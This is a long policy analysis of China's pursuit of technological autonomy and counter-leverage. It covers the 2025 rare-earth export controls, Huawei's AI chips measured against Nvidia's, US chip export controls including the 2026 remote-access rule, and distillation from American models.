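Xi called for both kinds of protection in a speech to the party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission on 10 April 2020, five weeks before Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. The immediate subject was the pandemic, which he described as a stress test of China's supply chains. CSIS has published the Chinese text of the speech beside an English translation, titled *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*.

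In the part of the speech about autonomy, Xi said he wanted at least one alternative source for every important product. In fields that affected national security, he wanted a domestic supply system that could keep running by itself at critical moments. He also called for more import substitution, the replacement of foreign products with Chinese ones.

Xi also wanted China to have leverage of its own. He told officials to strengthen industries in which China already led, naming high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment, and to develop some "assassin's mace" technologies. The Chinese expression refers to a weapon that gives its owner a decisive advantage. He said China should make international production chains more dependent on it, which would give it a powerful way to counter and deter foreigners who deliberately cut off its supplies.

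The Chinese wording of that sentence is more defensive than the CSIS translation suggests and more assertive than the party's own English version. The CSIS translation makes China's deterrent sound as though it is "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", but in the Chinese text it is foreigners who cut off supply. The party's version, published in 2021 under the same title, keeps the deterrent but replaces foreign dependence on China with a milder phrase about deepening China's involvement in global industry.

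Segal concludes from the speech that China's leaders see other countries' dependence on China as a form of self-reliance. This is broader than the usual meaning, since a country that others depend on can still depend on foreign suppliers. But it fits the policy, which aims to make China less vulnerable either by reducing its own dependence or by increasing other countries' dependence on it.

In the same speech, Xi called for resolute opposition to the "weaponization" of supply chains. He could oppose the practice and still prepare to answer it without contradiction, as many governments do with chemical or nuclear weapons. But China can also use the foreign dependence that deters a cut-off to win concessions on other matters, and a foreign buyer can't tell in advance how China will use it.

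Some Chinese scholars want to use the country's market in the same way. According to a CSIS summary, Lu Feng of Peking University called for a closed domestic supply chain for chips, in which Chinese companies would buy from one another. He also suggested using foreign companies' desire for Chinese customers to influence how far the controls went.

### The rare-earth restrictions of 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into small, powerful magnets for car motors, drones and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Refining is harder to replace than mining. Several countries have ore, but few have factories that can separate the metals, and in December 2023 China extended its export ban on separation technology to include magnet-making technology.

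On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, report that exports of magnets and processed materials fell by an estimated 70 percent. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers around the world had trouble getting supplies. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May for lack of magnets.

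Because the licences applied to every country, they also hurt companies in Europe, Japan and India that had played no part in the American tariffs. Chinese exporters lost sales too. But the licence system let Beijing adjust the pressure by approving applications faster or slower, without announcing a ban. It also made buyers explain what they needed and why. Johnson and colleagues add that a new tracking system lets officials follow rare-earth production and trade within China almost as it happens. China could thus both cut off supplies and gather information about their use, the two powers that Farrell and Newman describe.

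The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to lower the tariffs they had just raised. But Washington soon accused Beijing of holding back the magnets and retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software, aircraft engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. After talks in London in June, China approved more magnet exports and the United States lifted those restrictions.

The dispute resumed in the autumn, when Washington issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on related equipment, battery materials and technology. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value. Exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with possible military uses, would face case-by-case review.

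Johnson and colleagues see this as a copy of the American foreign direct product rule. China's commerce ministry defended the controls by pointing out that the American control list had more than 3,000 items, compared with about 900 on China's, and that some American rules had no minimum content threshold. It also accused Washington of introducing a series of new restrictions since talks in September. The Affiliates Rule may explain the timing, but Chinese officials had probably been preparing such detailed regulations for much longer than ten days.

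Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "critical software". Neither the tariff nor China's 0.1 percent rule took effect, because Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea on 30 October.

### What Washington conceded, and what has held

The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, halved a 20 percent tariff it had linked to fentanyl, and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. China paused the October controls for a year and promised to buy more American soybeans. It also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons.

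Washington kept the main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines that it had imposed between 2022 and 2024, although it has allowed some sales of AI chips. China mostly gained relief from measures that the United States had introduced or threatened in 2025. China's counter-leverage had made new threats more damaging for the United States to carry out, but it had not restored the supplies that China had already lost.

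The truce was still in place in early December 2026. On 9 November, the day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Fitzgerald reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) that both governments formalised the extension. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November and planned to meet again at a G20 summit (The News International, *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*, 2026).

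But China has kept the restrictions that hurt most. Global Rift points out that exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths on the April 2025 list. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony remains suspended until 27 January 2027, but that a separate ban on selling dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the American armed forces stays in force. A Chinese trade scholar told the party-controlled newspaper that the latest extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension can also be seen as a way for Beijing to renew the threat every two months.

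### Autonomy or counter-leverage?

The timing suggests that Washington eased its restrictions mainly because of China's counter-leverage. China's chip industry could not have changed much between April and June 2025, or between the Affiliates Rule in September and its suspension in November. The supply of magnets and the threat of wider shortages did change in those periods. American officials made the link explicit in June when they said they would lift their restrictions once the rare earths arrived.

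Washington also had other reasons to make concessions. American importers and farmers were complaining about the trade war, financial markets had fallen sharply after the April tariffs, and Trump wanted a deal with Xi. Some of Washington's concessions only reversed steps it had taken a few weeks earlier, perhaps partly to have something to trade away. The episode is strong evidence that China's restrictions mattered, but it can't show how much Washington would have conceded without them.

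A smaller dispute at the same time showed that counter-leverage doesn't require rare materials or advanced technology. Nexperia, a Dutch company whose Chinese owner is on the Entity List, makes cheap, simple chips for cars. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at the company. China then blocked exports from the Chinese factory that packaged most of its chips, and carmakers on several continents warned of stoppages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, connects the crisis with the Affiliates Rule in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*.

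China's autonomy in rare earths still mattered. It could restrict exports at little risk to its own factories because it had mines, refineries and magnet makers at home, even though it remained dependent on foreign chips. American factories had no quick substitute for Chinese magnets, so the episode supports Beijing's general warning about dependence, though here the United States was the dependent country.

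The events of 2025 give less support to the idea that China needs its own AI chips to resist foreign pressure, because China resisted fairly successfully that year without equalling Nvidia or TSMC. A defender of self-reliance could answer that such success depends on the other side backing down. If Trump had carried out his threats and accepted the shortage of magnets, China would have needed domestic substitutes for whatever he withheld.

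### Will buyers go elsewhere?

Counter-leverage may also weaken with use, because each threat gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers. In 2010, during an island dispute between China and Japan, Japanese companies reported that China was withholding rare earths from Japan. Analysts still disagree about how far Beijing formally stopped the shipments. Johnson and colleagues report that over the next decade, China's share of Japan's imports of several rare earths and related products fell from more than 78 percent to less than 40 percent.

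Liu and Yang found the same tendency more widely. They studied close elections that changed a country's government and therefore its relations with other countries. Luck partly decides a close election, which makes it easier to tell whether worse relations caused a change in trade. When relations worsened, the other countries tended to import less from that country, which limited its power over them.

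Washington began looking for other suppliers soon after the April restrictions. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Triolo lists later efforts, including an international meeting on critical minerals and a minerals stockpile called Project Vault. He estimates that replacing even part of the Chinese supply chain will eventually cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars.

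The guaranteed price guards against the low prices that ruined earlier rivals. Rare-earth prices soared after the 2010 dispute and then collapsed, and Molycorp, the mine's owner at the time, went bankrupt in 2015. A Chinese producer with lower costs can drive out new competitors by selling plenty of metal. If Beijing restricts supplies only occasionally, private buyers may return to the cheaper Chinese product between crises unless their governments pay them to buy elsewhere.

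Johnson and colleagues report estimates that large-scale substitution will take three to ten years. They think Beijing may care more about a shorter period, in which even temporary shortages could slow American weapons production before or during a crisis over Taiwan. Triolo expects China's controls to constrain American policy for at least a decade. He has long criticised the American controls, and his forecast assumes that the new mines and refineries will open slowly. Japan's experience suggests that he may be right about how long the constraint will last, but that China's leverage will weaken during that period.

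The same objection applies to American controls on chips, since each restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. Both governments therefore have to choose between using their leverage while it lasts and holding back to keep buyers dependent.

### Pressure that Chinese chips would not remove

In April 2025, American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent, which made much of the trade unprofitable. China exported over $1 trillion more in goods than it imported that year, so it would lose a lot if large foreign markets closed. Domestic chips can make China's factories more secure, but the factories still need foreign customers.

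Finance is another weak point. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and disconnected major Russian banks from SWIFT. China has its own system for payments in yuan, but many of its companies still borrow and trade in dollars. Segal describes efforts to reduce one part of this dependence by persuading technology companies to raise money in Shanghai, Beijing or Hong Kong instead of New York. Isolating Chinese banks would also do far more damage to Western economies than the measures against Russia did, which deters Western governments from trying it.

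China imports more than 70 percent of its crude oil, much of it by sea. Farrell and Newman point out that oil has many sellers, so one government would struggle to cut China off by refusing to sell. The greater danger is that a hostile navy might stop the tankers. Stockpiles, pipelines and electric cars reduce that danger, but better AI chips do very little about it.

In May 2025, Washington restricted exports of ethane and aircraft engine parts to China, showing that it could withhold many goods besides chips. China bought nearly all its imported ethane from the United States, and its new passenger jet, the C919, relies on Western engines.

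A war over Taiwan would bring many of these pressures at once. Chatham House estimates that Taiwan makes about 60 percent of the world's semiconductors, so an attack on the island could stop much of the supply without anyone imposing an embargo. In *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged that Chinese officials probably believe they have reduced the economic harm that sanctions, blockades and trade restrictions could do in a war. It warned that this belief, whether or not it is correct, could make such threats less effective deterrents.

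## How self-sufficient is China in AI, and have US controls slowed it?

China makes products at every layer of AI, from factory equipment to finished models, but it can't yet make enough advanced chips for its own companies. Its best AI chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, partly because Chinese laboratories have trained them on American chips.

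Low chip quality can cause a shortage, because China has to make several of its own AI chips to replace one of Nvidia's.

### Chipmaking tools

China depends on foreign suppliers most for lithography machines. The best ones print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has banned their export to China since 2019. ASML also ships about 90 percent of the next-best type, immersion machines, which use longer-wavelength light and a layer of water beneath the lens. China has bought many of these legally.

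Chinese factories use immersion machines to make chips that would normally need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, according to an April 2026 account by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. They print the finest layers in two, three or four passes. A modern 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen need these repeated passes. The method takes one and a half to two times as much machine time as TSMC's and ruins more chips.

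Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion lithography sales in 2024, or about 90 machines by AEI's estimate. AEI calculates that those machines alone could in theory process up to several million wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. Many of the machines presumably print older kinds of chip, however. They also need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out in China, so a Chinese factory can depend on the Dutch company even after buying its machines.

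China is trying to build its own lithography machines. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Such a prototype is still far from a machine that prints thousands of wafers a day. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, doesn't expect China's own advanced lithography machines to be ready until after 2030.

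Chinese companies have done much better with other tools. According to CSIS, they supplied 10 to 15 percent of China's chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Their share is now 40 percent in equipment for etching and for depositing thin films. One company, Naura, reportedly supplies 60 percent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. Most of these gains are probably in equipment for older chips, and China still imports about two-thirds of its tools.

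### Chip manufacturing

China has nearly enough manufacturing capacity to meet its own demand for ordinary chips, the kind that control cars, appliances and industrial machines. It has about half the world's capacity for them, according to CSIS. But Chinese-made chips of all kinds met only about 30 percent of Chinese demand in 2025, against a government target of 70 percent. The state had put an estimated $150 billion into the industry since 2014.

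SMIC's best mass-production process for AI chips fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030, because both companies are improving at a similar rate. SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process, which AEI estimates would cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with as few as 20 percent of the chips working.

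Until recently Huawei avoided much of this problem by using foreign chips. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found that TSMC had made its processors. AEI reports that most of the Ascends Huawei shipped that year came from a stockpile of TSMC wafers. Chinese factories were therefore less capable than Huawei's 2025 output suggested. Huawei's 2026 models depend much more on SMIC.

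### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory chips and connecting the stack to the processor through thousands of tiny wires. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, and American controls have cut Chinese AI chipmakers off from these suppliers' latest products. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, also makes HBM, but Chinese HBM is about two generations behind.

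Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and that half will use a slower, more plentiful type of memory, probably from CXMT. About 430,000 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and another 80,000 will use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000, or about one in six, will have Chinese-made HBM.

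The slower memory makes a chip less versatile. A language model first reads the user's question, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which requires moving a lot of data in and out of memory. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR, which has the slower memory, for reading questions. It is keeping its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can also handle writing answers.

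Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. After that, Huawei will need more smuggled memory or a much larger supply from CXMT.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Epoch AI's estimates show the combined effect of Huawei's lower output and slower chips. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

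| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Chip compared below | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed at low precision | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Total computing power, 2026 | 880,000 H100 equivalents | 23 million H100 equivalents |

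Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much work, so the chips it makes provide less than 4 percent as much total computing power. These estimates are based on reported shipments and memory supplies, but even the top of Epoch AI's range is only 6 percent. Huawei compares better on tasks that depend on memory speed, where the two companies' chips may offer equal value for money. It also connects more chips into one system, with 384 in its CloudMatrix compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

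An earlier forecast makes the estimate more credible. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and two million in 2026. Huawei seems to have met the first figure, though largely with processors made by TSMC. Even on those generous assumptions, the forecast put Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027 as Nvidia improved.

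The speed gap between individual Western and Chinese chips had been shrinking. Epoch AI's earlier *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018 but only three times as fast when Huawei's leading chip was the 910C. The gap in the table is nearly seven times. The two studies may measure speed differently, but a setback would be unsurprising because Huawei's 950 has about 40 percent less processor silicon than the 910C. Huawei probably reduced it because SMIC, unlike TSMC, would have produced too many defective chips at the larger size.

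Huawei announced in September 2026 that its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive nine months early (Cooter, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, 2026). But the company admitted that it couldn't meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). It had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026.

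Comparing Huawei with Nvidia understates China's position, because China has other suppliers and doesn't need as much computing power as Nvidia sells worldwide. CSIS counts at least nine Chinese suppliers that have shipped, or taken orders for, more than 10,000 AI chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its own. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output has more than 400 times the computing power of the 2,048-chip cluster that DeepSeek used to train V3. Newer models need far more computing power than V3 did, and companies use many of their chips to serve customers, but the supply is enough to keep a substantial AI industry running through an embargo.

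### Why market share misleads

Chinese suppliers look much stronger when measured by their share of the Chinese market. CSIS cites a forecast that they will supply 50 percent of China's AI chips in 2026. The research firm Bernstein estimates that the domestic share was 17 percent in 2023 and will reach 55 percent by 2027, according to Forkast. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026).

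A rising domestic share can mean only that imports have fallen. Suppose China buys 17 domestic AI chips and 83 foreign ones. If foreign sales drop to 14, the domestic share rises from 17 to 55 percent even though Chinese factories make no more chips, and China's total purchases fall from 100 chips to 31.

Chinese output has also grown. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, said that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report that relays The Register. Both companies have reasons to stress Nvidia's decline, since Huawei wants customers to see it as the safe choice and Nvidia wants Washington to let it sell more in China.

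Bernstein also expects China's production capacity to exceed its demand by 2028. This forecast is hard to reconcile with Huawei's shortages, or with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's computing output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. Bernstein may be counting chips, or their sales value, without adjusting for speed.

### Software and models

Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools the company has developed for almost two decades. Huawei opened its equivalent, CANN, to outside developers in August 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia’s Void in China* (2025). China therefore has its own software for running AI, but Epoch AI considers it far less mature, so Huawei's chips probably spend more time idle than the figures above suggest. Chinese companies still rely heavily on American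 software to design advanced chips, and Washington withheld that software for several weeks in 2025.

Chinese laboratories can design, train and release competitive models themselves. In November 2026 the Beijing company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times that size. But according to The Straits Times, even leading laboratories such as DeepSeek still train mostly on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run the finished models. It isn't clear that DeepSeek could train equally good models on Huawei chips alone.

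### American controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling their best AI chips to China and restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies or military uses. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called the new controls a "genuine landmark" in US-China relations.

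The US rules had gaps. They restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with one another, so Nvidia made chips that exchanged data more slowly and kept selling to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that officials underestimated how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips. The limits on factories were meant to hold SMIC to much older technology, but it made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023.

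American allies moved more slowly. Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict some lithography machines, but the Dutch did not extend their controls to more immersion machines until September 2024. AEI argues that Chinese factories used the delay to stockpile these machines.

On 17 October 2023 Washington restricted the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China. *All In*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, described the new rules as a bet that allies and companies would eventually go along with them, and that China would not replace American technology quickly enough. CNAS (2023) welcomed the closer cooperation with allies but warned that the rules left access to cloud computing unresolved. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20.

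The next big package, in December 2024, restricted HBM and lengthened the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the package also offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted similar controls. The following month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

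President Trump then reversed course on individual chips. His administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, which halted sales, but said in July that it would grant them. Fortune (2025) reported that by late August some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had not shipped any chips under them. The company had agreed to give the American government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales, though they had not settled the details. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that this would help China develop better models and make the controls harder to enforce.

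### Renting American chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's chips could use them over the internet. Alibaba, for example, used Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that another company operated on its behalf, according to the *New York Times*. American export law covers the shipment of goods, and the government had long held that renting out computing power is not an export.

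A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gets round this by regulating the chips in the data centre. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also applies if the owner of chips already abroad later starts using them this way.

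The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting work between data centres that share resources, because the rule counts those centres' chips together.

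Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers the United States has not approved, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing controls through data centres in third countries.

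Congress has considered going further. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department direct power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republicans and two Democrats are behind the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Fifteen members from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban the sale and servicing of important chipmaking tools, including immersion machines. It would press allies to adopt the same rules and require Washington to act alone if they refused. In early December 2026 lawmakers were still considering tighter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

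The November rule threatens at least one leading Chinese laboratory. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast was reported only a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot might still get licences, rent from providers that stay below the limit, or find more chips in China. Still, the forecast suggests that Moonshot does not have enough Chinese chips to replace the computing power it rents overseas.

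### Distillation

Chinese laboratories also depend on American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to respond similarly. The weaker model learns in weeks what may have taken the stronger one's developers years and huge amounts of computing power to work out. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to do this and have been adding safeguards. A provider can, for example, hide the steps by which its model reached an answer, or block accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions.

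These safeguards seem to be having an effect. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times cited one person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the American government and their American competitors.

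If a Chinese laboratory needs a foreign model's answers to train its own models, someone abroad can withhold them, so the laboratory is not autonomous even if all its chips are Chinese. This dependence is weaker than dependence on foreign chips, because the laboratory can distil from open-weight models (train on their answers) without anyone's permission, and it can keep using answers it collected before safeguards blocked access. Chinese researchers could also produce more training data themselves, but that would take time and computing power that distillation saves.

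### Do the controls keep China behind?

The controls have almost certainly left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips and could pay for them, and Huawei can't make enough to fill the gap. Nvidia said in 2025 that its sales forecast for the July quarter would have been $8 billion higher without the restrictions, Fortune reported. CSIS, which is critical of the controls, accepts that in the short term they slowed China's use of large AI models and effectively stopped its factories from advancing beyond 7 nanometres.

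Other evidence is harder to interpret. Huawei's 60 percent price rise suggests a severe shortage, but memory was scarce everywhere in 2026, and Nvidia's customers faced increases of more than 15 percent. The controls also can't explain all of SMIC's difficulties, since advanced chipmaking is hard even for companies that can buy every machine, and Intel has struggled with it for years.

The strongest objection is that if China were badly short of computing power, its laboratories' models should be much further behind than they are. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the new restrictions could leave them up to nine months behind. Chinese researchers have been good at getting more from fewer chips, but their laboratories have also used stockpiled and smuggled Nvidia chips, weaker chips bought legally, chips rented abroad and the answers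 of American models. The small gap is therefore at least as much evidence that the controls leaked as that computing power doesn't matter.

Until November 2026, the controls mainly restricted where Chinese companies could keep their chips. If the new rule and the safeguards against distillation hold, 2027 will provide a better test. If Chinese models then fall steadily further behind, that would be good evidence that the controls work. If the gap stays the same, either Chinese chips and methods have made up for the loss or the new restrictions have gaps too.

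### Did the controls speed up substitution?

CSIS argues that the main effect of the controls has been to give Chinese suppliers customers. The government had spent heavily on the industry since 2014, yet Chinese chipmakers kept buying foreign tools because they were better. Once chipmakers could no longer count on getting foreign tools or having them serviced, worse Chinese tools became the safer choice. Chinese toolmakers then earned more and learned from their customers' complaints. American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China would have grown much faster if Chinese factories had not been replacing their equipment.

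The timing supports this. Chinese toolmakers' share of the market barely changed during seven years of subsidies, then more than doubled in the four years after 2021. But subsidies can take years to produce a tool that works, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The government has also ordered companies to buy Chinese. In 2024, for example, it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Such orders may be a response to American pressure, but Beijing has wanted companies to buy Chinese since at least 2006.

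CSIS is less convincing in claiming that the controls are producing "true" innovation. Its examples include the EUV prototype and a university's optical chip, neither of which is close to replacing the machines and chips that China can't import. An embargo can create strong demand for a substitute without providing the skill to build one. Of the restricted tools, China is furthest from making EUV machines, which are under the strictest controls.

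Both claims can be true because the controls reduce the computing power that Chinese companies have today while increasing the sales of Chinese chipmakers, who will supply the computing power of the 2030s. Epoch AI's memory forecast suggests that the second effect may take years to make up for the first. Nvidia's supply of high-bandwidth memory was 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 but should be 11 times as large by 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in the computing power it gets from each gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two gaps implies that all-Chinese AI chips provided about 1/200 of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and would provide about 1/100 in 2028, despite the Chinese industry's rapid growth.

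### What would settle the argument?

To isolate the effect of the US controls, researchers would need to compare China as it is with a China that could have bought whatever it liked. Most of the debate instead compares China with the United States, or China today with China in 2021.

Chipmaking tools allow a rough test of whether the controls sped up substitution, because some faced strict controls early while factories making older chips could go on buying others. If Chinese suppliers gained ground much faster in the controlled group, after allowing for how difficult each tool is to make, the controls probably sped up substitution. If they gained equally in both groups, subsidies and government orders would be a better explanation. CSIS finds the clearest shift to Chinese products in ordinary chips, which is hard to explain by the controls alone because they mostly left those chips alone.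 CSIS attributes the shift partly to fear of future restrictions, which is plausible, but Chinese factories also have so much capacity for ordinary chips that they might have won these customers on price.

There is no reliable public count of how much computing power Chinese laboratories use, including chips they rent abroad, and the companies have good reason to keep their usage secret. With such a count, researchers could compare laboratories that lost their overseas chips in November 2026 with those that relied on chips in China.

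The organisations in this debate also tend to stress the evidence that suits their recommendations. AEI wants Washington to close what it calls a lithography loophole, so it presents the controls as effective enough to keep but too weak in places. As evidence that they work, it estimates that China has only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led chip industry's capacity. As evidence of the weaknesses, it calculates what Chinese machines could theoretically print. These claims are compatible, but the calculation is of little use for assessing memory, which Epoch AI considers the tighter limit for now. FDD, which also favours a tougher line, has highlighted the Pentagon's finding that the PLA still relies on American AI chips. That is evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show whether the controls are reducing China's capabilities or only raising its costs.

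On the other side, a trade lawyer who specialises in the semiconductor industry wrote the CSIS study with two co-authors, and American chip companies have lost billions of dollars to the controls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, has argued that lost sales in China leave American chipmakers with less to spend on research. This is a fair point about the cost to the United States, but it isn't evidence that the controls have helped China.

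Selling China more chips, as critics of the controls often recommend, is less likely to keep it dependent now than before 2018, when Chinese companies preferred foreign chips and Beijing mostly let them buy what they wanted. When Washington approved the H200, Beijing told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and in May 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. Some laboratories would still buy as many H200s as they could get, which would help them train better models soon, but these sales would probably do little to stop the state from building up Huawei.

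## What does autonomy cost, and can it weaken China?

Autonomy means that some Chinese companies use slower domestic chips instead of faster foreign ones, and that the state spends money on subsidies, some of which is wasted. China can probably bear both. It would be more serious if autonomy weakened the PLA. One influential theory predicts that it will, because a country that makes everything itself tends to fall behind countries that share the work.

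### The case against making everything at home

Governments have traditionally preferred to make their own weapons, since a foreign supplier can stop deliveries or sell the same technology to an enemy. Stephen Brooks, an American political scientist, argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that no state, including the great powers, can now stay at the front of military technology unless it relies partly on foreign companies to make its weapons.

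From the late 1970s, new technology became so expensive to develop that companies began sharing the cost with foreign partners. Better transport and communications also let them place each step of production wherever it was done best. ASML's most advanced lithography machines, for example, use mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Each specialist sells to the world market and can spend heavily on improving one product. A country that wants to make the whole machine itself has to match every specialist while relying mainly on its own customers to fund the work.

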